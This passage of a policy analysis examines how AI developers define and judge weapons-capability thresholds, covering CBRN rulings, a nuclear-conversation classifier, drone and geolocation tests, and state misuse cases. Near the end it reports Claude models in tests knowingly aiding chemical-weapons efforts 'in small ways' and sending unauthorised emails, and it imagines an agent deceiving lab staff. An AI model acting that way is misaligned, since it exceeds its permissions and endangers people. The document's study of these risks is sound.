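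Even if every earlier argument carries over, a new model could cross the old threshold but fall short of the new one. Mythos 5 may have done so. Anthropic found that the model can "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors," which is very close to the February text's condition about help. But Anthropic did not say how destructive a weapon the model could help a team make, so it is unclear whether the model would have met the old condition about harm.

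There may be an innocent explanation for the timing. "Significantly help" is vague, and people often discover that a definition is vague only when they apply it to a difficult case. Anthropic also published the revision with the changes marked, disclosed the uplift it had found and added safeguards. But it was probably already testing Mythos 5 when it chose the new wording, so it could have known whether the model would meet the revised threshold. It could have removed most of the doubt by assessing Mythos 5 under both versions.

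### Judging one's own threshold

ConductAtlas notes that Anthropic alone decided that the change was a clarification, and that outside reviewers or regulators might see it differently. The same worry applies to the whole process, because the company writes and revises the threshold, chooses the tests, interprets the results and earns money from releasing the model. Even honest staff may give too much weight to whatever favours a release, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

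Anthropic has some internal checks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Reports. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from publicly raising safety concerns. It also commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review does not consider whether the company's conclusions were right.

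Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report's conclusions only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research *and* the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions for themselves. A model could cross the threshold for novel weapons without crossing the one for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, and it must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot overturn the decision.

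Outside organizations contributed some of the evidence on Mythos 5. The consultancy Deloitte ran one of the panels of expert testers, and Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA test. Neither judged what all the results together implied. Similarly, SecureBio tests OpenAI's models, but OpenAI decides on the rating.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, also on LessWrong, is the most direct outside check on a ruling about novel weapons. Written with access only to the public evidence, it agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the threshold but argues that the evidence is too thin for more powerful models. Much of that evidence came from panels that may have had fewer than ten experts, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons.

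They also suspect that Anthropic did not bring out the model's full ability in the RNA test. They estimate that the human participants had resources worth two to ten times the model's, which cost about $50. Such a mistake would make the model look weaker than it is, which would bias the result towards the ruling Anthropic reached. Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in October 2024, when it said that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step, though it thought the effect on safety was minimal.

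Their most serious complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk for Mythos 5.1, although it had given outside organisations access to assess other risks, such as autonomous behaviour. They want an outsider to see the unpublished data and publish a conclusion, as SecureBio did for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. In its own policy, Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and says that third parties should ideally decide whether developers' arguments are adequate. For now, this is a recommendation to the industry and to governments, and Anthropic makes these decisions itself.

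### Reflection's ruling on Beam

Anthropic and OpenAI ask whether a model gives an attacker a certain amount of help. Reflection, which also judged its own model, asked whether Beam adds anything material to what comparable open-weight models already offer. It concluded in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that Beam does not, and rated the model's biological risk "Limited".

Beam's test results were mostly ordinary for its class. It came eighth of 13 open-weight models on general molecular biology and eleventh on both tests that had it work as an agent. It came first, with 61%, on a test of laboratory work with human pathogens, but four other models scored within about one percentage point of it. Reflection also considered the practical barriers to making a weapon and the wide availability of similar models.

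A model can be dangerous even if it is no more capable than its rivals. All 13 models beat the expert reference score of 31% on the pathogen test, so Beam's place among them shows only that it is about as capable as the others. Beam also scored more than twice the expert average on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic uses the expert average on a version of that test as its mark for notable capability, and treats strong models as having reached its threshold for known weapons unless there is compelling evidence to the contrary. Anthropic might well have decided that Beam had reached that threshold, so the two companies could publish seemingly opposite rulings even if they agreed on every fact about the model.

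Reflection's reasoning has considerable merit. Withholding Beam would prevent little harm if attackers can already download an equally useful model, and would deprive everyone else of its benefits. Reflection argues that open weights let researchers inspect a model, look for vulnerabilities and make such systems safer.

Once people have downloaded Beam, Reflection cannot withdraw it. The company can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone use it. Anthropic, by contrast, controls access to Mythos 5, so if new evidence showed that the model was more dangerous than the company thought, it could tighten the filters or withdraw the model the same day. A developer that cannot correct its mistakes should arguably need stronger evidence before a release, but Reflection's test requires less, since the model only has to be no worse than others.

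Reflection's trial also has the general weaknesses of a moving baseline. It had no group without a model, and small increases in risk can add up from one release to the next.

Anthropic used this kind of reasoning when it defended the release of Mythos 5, saying that it did not consider the risk of a state getting unrestricted access to be higher than for other models on the market. But its policy requires it to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because of such a comparison, it must also explain how the comparison affected its decision and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Reflection could adopt a similar rule by publishing two ratings for Beam, one relative to other open-weight models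 and one relative to a world without them.

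## Existing weapons, conventional arms and AI systems that do the building

The rulings on Mythos 5, GPT-Rosalind-6 and Beam all concern help with chemical or biological weapons. The 2023 definition was wider, covering access to existing weapons and naming no particular type of weapon. In its example, the model assembled the weapon while a human assisted. Cybersecurity thresholds, usage policies and state laws cover some of what the chemical and biological thresholds leave out, but they also have gaps.

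### Buying, stealing and breaking in

Someone can get an existing weapon by buying or stealing it, or take control of it by breaking into the computers that operate it. A buyer or thief might want a model's help finding a source or deceiving people, while an intruder would want help with hacking.

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers buying and stealing to some extent, though less than it used to. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 policy, quotes the threshold as covering help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons", so help with obtaining was enough by itself. Evaluators also had to assume that the attackers had funding and up to a year, which made a purchase more realistic. Anthropic now requires help with deploying the weapon as well, so a model that could only find a seller would probably not qualify.

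OpenAI's High threshold covers only creating a weapon. OpenAI's biological tests include an acquisition stage, but that stage covers materials, not finished weapons. The company mentions access to a weapon only in its description of nuclear risk, for which it has no threshold.

One misuse case that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 comes close to acquisition. A user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude find suppliers and draft requests for goods with both civilian and military uses, such as sensors and oxygen systems for aircrew. Anthropic thinks the goods were probably for Russian government and defence customers, whom the emails concealed. It found the activity hard to detect because each request looked ordinary by itself. A capability threshold would hardly help here, since almost any chatbot can write to a supplier, and the requests were harmful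 because of the user's purpose, which a test of the model cannot measure.

Cybersecurity thresholds cover break-ins better. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI lists "hacking military or industrial systems" among the catastrophes that could follow. It already rates GPT-Rosalind-6 as Critical in this category. That does not mean the model can take control of a weapon, because the threshold does not distinguish a missile battery from a power company, and an intruder who gets into a military network may still be unable to fire anything.

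Google DeepMind and Meta also cover cyberattacks in their frameworks. Anthropic's scaling policy has no cybersecurity threshold, but Anthropic covers cyber offence in the separate compliance framework it wrote for California's SB 53.

A model that persuaded a guard to hand over a weapon would fit none of these thresholds well. OpenAI includes such deception, called social engineering, under Long-range Autonomy, a category it is still researching and has set no threshold for.

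### Who still covers nuclear weapons

Google DeepMind's thresholds still include nuclear and radiological weapons, and METR found in December 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon covered them too. OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped their nuclear and radiological thresholds.

OpenAI explained its decision in April 2025. It accepts that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but argues that making a working weapon requires a great deal of classified information and expertise, and that the physical barriers are significant. Because the work takes so many resources and the law restricts both the information and the equipment, OpenAI concludes that nobody can fully study it outside a classified setting. High barriers suggest that the risk is low, but because they are hard to study, OpenAI cannot be sure how much a model lowers them.

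The arguments also apply poorly to radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so do not depend on the same secrets. OpenAI's only separate reason for dropping them is that nuclear risks are likely to be much more severe and so get priority. A radiological attack would probably kill far fewer people than the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, though the contamination could be very expensive.

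OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons and tests whether they refuse. If a model gained a nuclear or radiological capability, the company's listed response is to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government.

Anthropic dropped its nuclear and radiological thresholds in February 2026 without giving a reason. In the announcement, it described its ASL-3 deployment standard as "primarily about risks from chemical and biological weapons", so the change may have brought the thresholds into line with the safeguards.

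Anthropic still covers nuclear and radiological threats in its compliance framework for SB 53, as the California definition does. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was recruiting analysts for nuclear, chemical and biological harm in July. An earlier advertisement asked for knowledge of radiological "dirty bombs", according to Mediafax's *Anthropic caută un expert în arme pentru a opri „utilizarea abuzivă catastrofală”*, a Romanian summary of a BBC report. Some experts told the BBC they worried that such work gives AI tools information about weapons, even if developers instruct the tools not to use it.

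Anthropic's proposal that governments should be able to block dangerous AI deployments, however, omits nuclear weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the proposal's four catastrophic risks as biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities, loss of control, and AI that automates its own development.

### A classifier for nuclear conversations

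Anthropic's main public work on nuclear risk is a partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA experts had been trying since April 2024 to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. This arrangement eases the difficulty OpenAI described, because government specialists can judge answers against classified knowledge without sharing it with the company.

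In August 2025 the partners announced a classifier that sorts nuclear conversations into harmless and concerning ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) gives the example of a scientist asking about reactors and a spy looking for weapons secrets, whom the classifier is meant to tell apart. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the classifier is based on a list of risk indicators that the NNSA selected. The developers validated it on more than 300 invented prompts, which meant they didn't need to use customers' conversations, and the NNSA checked whether its classifications were correct.

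The classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. Anthropic had already deployed it on Claude's traffic, where early data suggested it worked well. The company planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum so other developers could build their own classifiers.

A few hundred prompts are too few to measure how often a classifier makes rare mistakes. If a classifier wrongly flags one in 100 harmless conversations, a test with 150 harmless prompts would still show no errors about 22% of the time. Across a million harmless conversations, that classifier would wrongly flag 10,000. Invented prompts may also be easier to sort than real ones, because the people who write them know whether each one is meant to be flagged.

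The classifier evaluates conversations, so its accuracy is not evidence of how much nuclear uplift Claude could give. A developer can use such a safeguard without deciding whether its model has reached a threshold. This makes sense for a capability that outsiders can hardly measure. But without a threshold, the developer has made no advance commitment to stronger protection when its models improve.

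### Anthropic's tests of targeting and drone software

Conventional weapons, such as guns, missiles and armed drones, appear in none of the capability thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI currently test. Anthropic nevertheless tested two related abilities for *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026): finding people from scattered information and writing software for weapons.

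The tests of how well models find people had three parts. In the first, models had to match social media accounts that belonged to the same person, using 200 sets of invented posts about protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. Claude Mythos Preview did best and took about 11 minutes on a typical set, while a person would need about two and a half hours just to read one. In the second, models had to identify where 6,000 real photographs were taken, without any tools. In the third, they had to work out where 1,697 people lived from a week of old Twitter posts with the names removed.

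For weapons software, models wrote code to control a small simulated drone. They received the results of each test flight and could revise the code before the next one. The three tasks were reaching a vehicle, dropping a payload on a target, and finding a destination when satellite navigation was unreliable. The table gives the results for photographs, posts and the vehicle task.

| Model | Typical error, photographs | Typical error, posts | Launches that hit the vehicle |
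|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 20 km | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 21 km | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 22 km | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 31 km | 0.7% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 26 km | 1.6% |

Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photographs. It compares them with top players of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a street scene is. These players have a typical error of 151 km, but they saw different images from the models and could look around the scene. Many photographs posted online also show well-known places, which might make them easier to locate. The claim therefore needs a test in which people and models see the same pictures.

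A typical error of 20 km may make the results for posts sound more alarming than they are. At least one model placed 135 people, or 8% of the total, within a kilometre of home. Of these, 95 had given away their location by naming a street, a venue or a university building, and Anthropic thinks that 23 more were mostly lucky guesses. Anthropic also checked that the models had not memorised the data. The models' main advantage may be that they can search everyone's posts more cheaply than any human analyst could.

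The models did much worse on harder drone tasks. Claude Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of its launches and a moving one on 47%, but no model reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged or trying to escape. Most models dropped payloads accurately on stationary targets, but the best model succeeded only 28% of the time on the hardest payload setting. No model completed the hardest navigation setting.

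The percentages for the vehicle task count every launch, including the early ones a model learned from. A model that missed six times and then hit six times would score 50%, even though its final software worked. The scores may therefore understate how good the finished code was.

Claude Opus 5 also beat both Mythos models at hitting the vehicle, although the Mythos models were better at locating photographs. Anthropic assumes by default that a generally stronger model has at least the chemical and biological capabilities of earlier ones. That assumption is probably reasonable for closely related skills, but these results suggest that developers should be careful about extending it to quite different ones.

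Anthropic acknowledges that it did not measure uplift directly. No one attempted the drone tasks without a model, so the tests do not show how far a hobbyist with ordinary software would get. Anthropic calls the results a floor, since the models had neither internet access nor a human partner. That is a fair description of the models' skill in the simulator, but it is less clearly true for real weapons, because the simulated camera images were much simpler than real ones, which made some of the work easier.

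### Conventional weapons work that Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's threat investigators had already found people using Claude for this kind of work. Their September 2026 report describes six cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four, the users developed weapons software. The other two were the Russian procurement case and an effort to collect public information about foreign energy weapons and their suppliers.

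The group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers on three missile and rocket programmes. It test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. In Russia, a small team of freelancers worked on a swarm of attack drones that could select human targets and detonate without anyone's approval. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real hardware.

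One Chinese user produced a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system. Another built software for planning attacks on air defences and, partway through, changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

The users in the four software cases already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. Claude mainly replaced or sped up skilled labour, as it did for the scientists in the biological cases. Neither set of cases is a good guide to how common such use is.

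Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to these users and introduced new classifiers for requests about weapons development and high-yield explosives. But the bans could not undo work the users had already finished. The Yemeni group had built simulation tools that run without Claude, and the user planning attacks on air defences also had a model running on an internal network.

### Many small attacks

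Thresholds for mass-casualty weapons miss this kind of help because each use of a conventional weapon usually harms few people. In an invented example, an army launches 20,000 drones in a year, and better software raises the share that hit their targets from 30% to 35%, which adds 1,000 hits. If each additional hit killed two people, the software would have contributed to 2,000 deaths. That total is on the scale of what OpenAI calls severe harm, although no single strike is.

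The state laws would not count those deaths together because they apply only to harm from a single incident. Their weapons clause covers only CBRN weapons, so it would exclude even one very large conventional attack. OpenAI could add up the deaths under its definition of severe harm, but conventional arms would meet its requirement for a new outcome only if AI made them accessible to new groups or much cheaper.

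Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions weapons development, but the company currently tests it only for research on AI. The remaining restriction is its Usage Policy, which prohibits customers from designing or developing weapons but, unlike a capability threshold, does not specify how strong Anthropic's protections must be before it releases a more capable model. A usage policy is even weaker for an open-weight model like Kimi K3, because the developer cannot ban someone who runs a downloaded copy.

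### Lawful military use

A developer that wanted a threshold for conventional weapons would also have to decide who it wanted to stop. International treaties prohibit biological and chemical weapons, so a developer can refuse to help anyone make them without turning away many legitimate customers. But governments can legally own most conventional arms. An engineer working for a country under attack may need the same drone software as the freelancers in Russia, and a test of the model would give the same result for both.

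Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department shows how difficult this can be. According to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*, the department wanted to use Claude for "all legal purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Mediafax reports that the American military was still using Claude in the war with Iran, through systems from the software company Palantir. The Decoder also reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

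Anthropic therefore bans some users for weapons work while its model supports one country's armed forces. This can be consistent if the company judges users by who they are and what oversight they have, but that judgement is political as well as technical. Anthropic has treated users more uniformly on weapons that choose targets without human approval, objecting to them for both the Pentagon and the Russian team.

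### What counts as human assistance

In all these cases a person wanted the weapon and used the model as a tool. OpenAI's Critical threshold also covers a model that can carry out the full production cycle of a biological threat by itself once someone has connected it to equipment.

The clause requires only that the model be *able* to do the work once connected, so OpenAI could apply it before anyone gives the model access to a laboratory. The model must complete the full cycle, so one that needed a technician for one step might fall short. The clause does not cover chemical weapons. It also does not require the model to have goals of its own, since a person could set the goal and then leave.

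The hardest phrase to interpret is "without human intervention". An AI agent might plan a project, pay a commercial laboratory to do the physical work and correct its own mistakes, while the laboratory's staff have no idea what the work is for. This agent would meet the clause if only human judgement about the project counts as intervention, but not if any human action does. Counting only judgement fits the clause's purpose better, because the danger is that an attack would no longer need a knowledgeable person who might refuse or make mistakes.

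OpenAI defines Long-range Autonomy more clearly, as carrying out a long series of harmful actions "without being directed by a human", including deceiving people when necessary. Under that definition, a worker the agent tricks counts as one of its tools. The 2023 phrase "with human assistance" is broader, since it could cover a willing accomplice, a deceived technician or someone who only switches on a machine.

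California's law has a similar difficulty. Its weapons clause refers to "expert-level assistance", which suggests that a person is being assisted. A separate clause, set out in a California State Assembly analysis, covers AI systems acting without *meaningful* human oversight, which a deceived technician would hardly provide. But that clause applies only to cyberattacks and certain serious crimes. If an agent built a weapon at nobody's request, prosecutors might be unable to act until one of those crimes occurred.

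### Automated laboratories and designed viruses

AI systems have run real experiments, though only narrow ones. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and the system planned and carried out ordinary chemical reactions. People moved sample plates between machines but made none of the decisions. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 experiments for an automated laboratory. The experiments cut the cost of producing a protein by about 40% compared with an earlier method.

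Both projects involved well-understood processes whose results a machine could measure. The full cycle in OpenAI's clause would require a system to handle many kinds of work and recover from failures it had not been prepared for. The bioengineering researcher in War on the Rocks who called laboratory automation poor probably meant this broader ability, so the two successes do not contradict that assessment.

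AI has also designed complete, working viruses. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) used models trained on genetic sequences to write whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. They started from a small, well-studied and harmless virus, and excluded viruses that infect humans and other animals from the training data.

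The experiment showed that a model can design a working viral genome, at least for a very simple virus. People chose the goal, selected the designs and did the laboratory work, so the model did not come close to carrying out the full cycle. The result is more relevant to Anthropic's threshold on novel weapons, because design is part of what a scarce specialist might contribute. Even for that threshold the evidence is limited, because nobody has shown that the method works for larger viruses or for ones that infect people.

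In October 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* concluded that no public evidence shows an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained materials for one, run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous organism or released such an organism. The article's greater concern is that an agent given a broad research goal, access to outside tools and little supervision might take a dangerous step that nobody asked for.

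Anthropic has seen minor versions of the behaviour behind this concern. SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing* quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, when operating a computer in tests, sometimes knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways". The models went along with a harmful project in these tests but did not start one. In rare cases, Opus 4.6 also sent unauthorised emails to complete a task, though these were unrelated to weapons.

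OpenAI treats an agent that acts harmfully on its own as a separate problem from a malicious user. To argue that such an agent is safe, OpenAI can try to show that the agent cannot act autonomously, that it reliably follows instructions that rule out harm, that people or other systems would stop it in time, or that it lacks the access it would need. Lack of ability becomes harder to show as agents improve, and lack of access becomes harder to show when researchers connect agents to laboratories.
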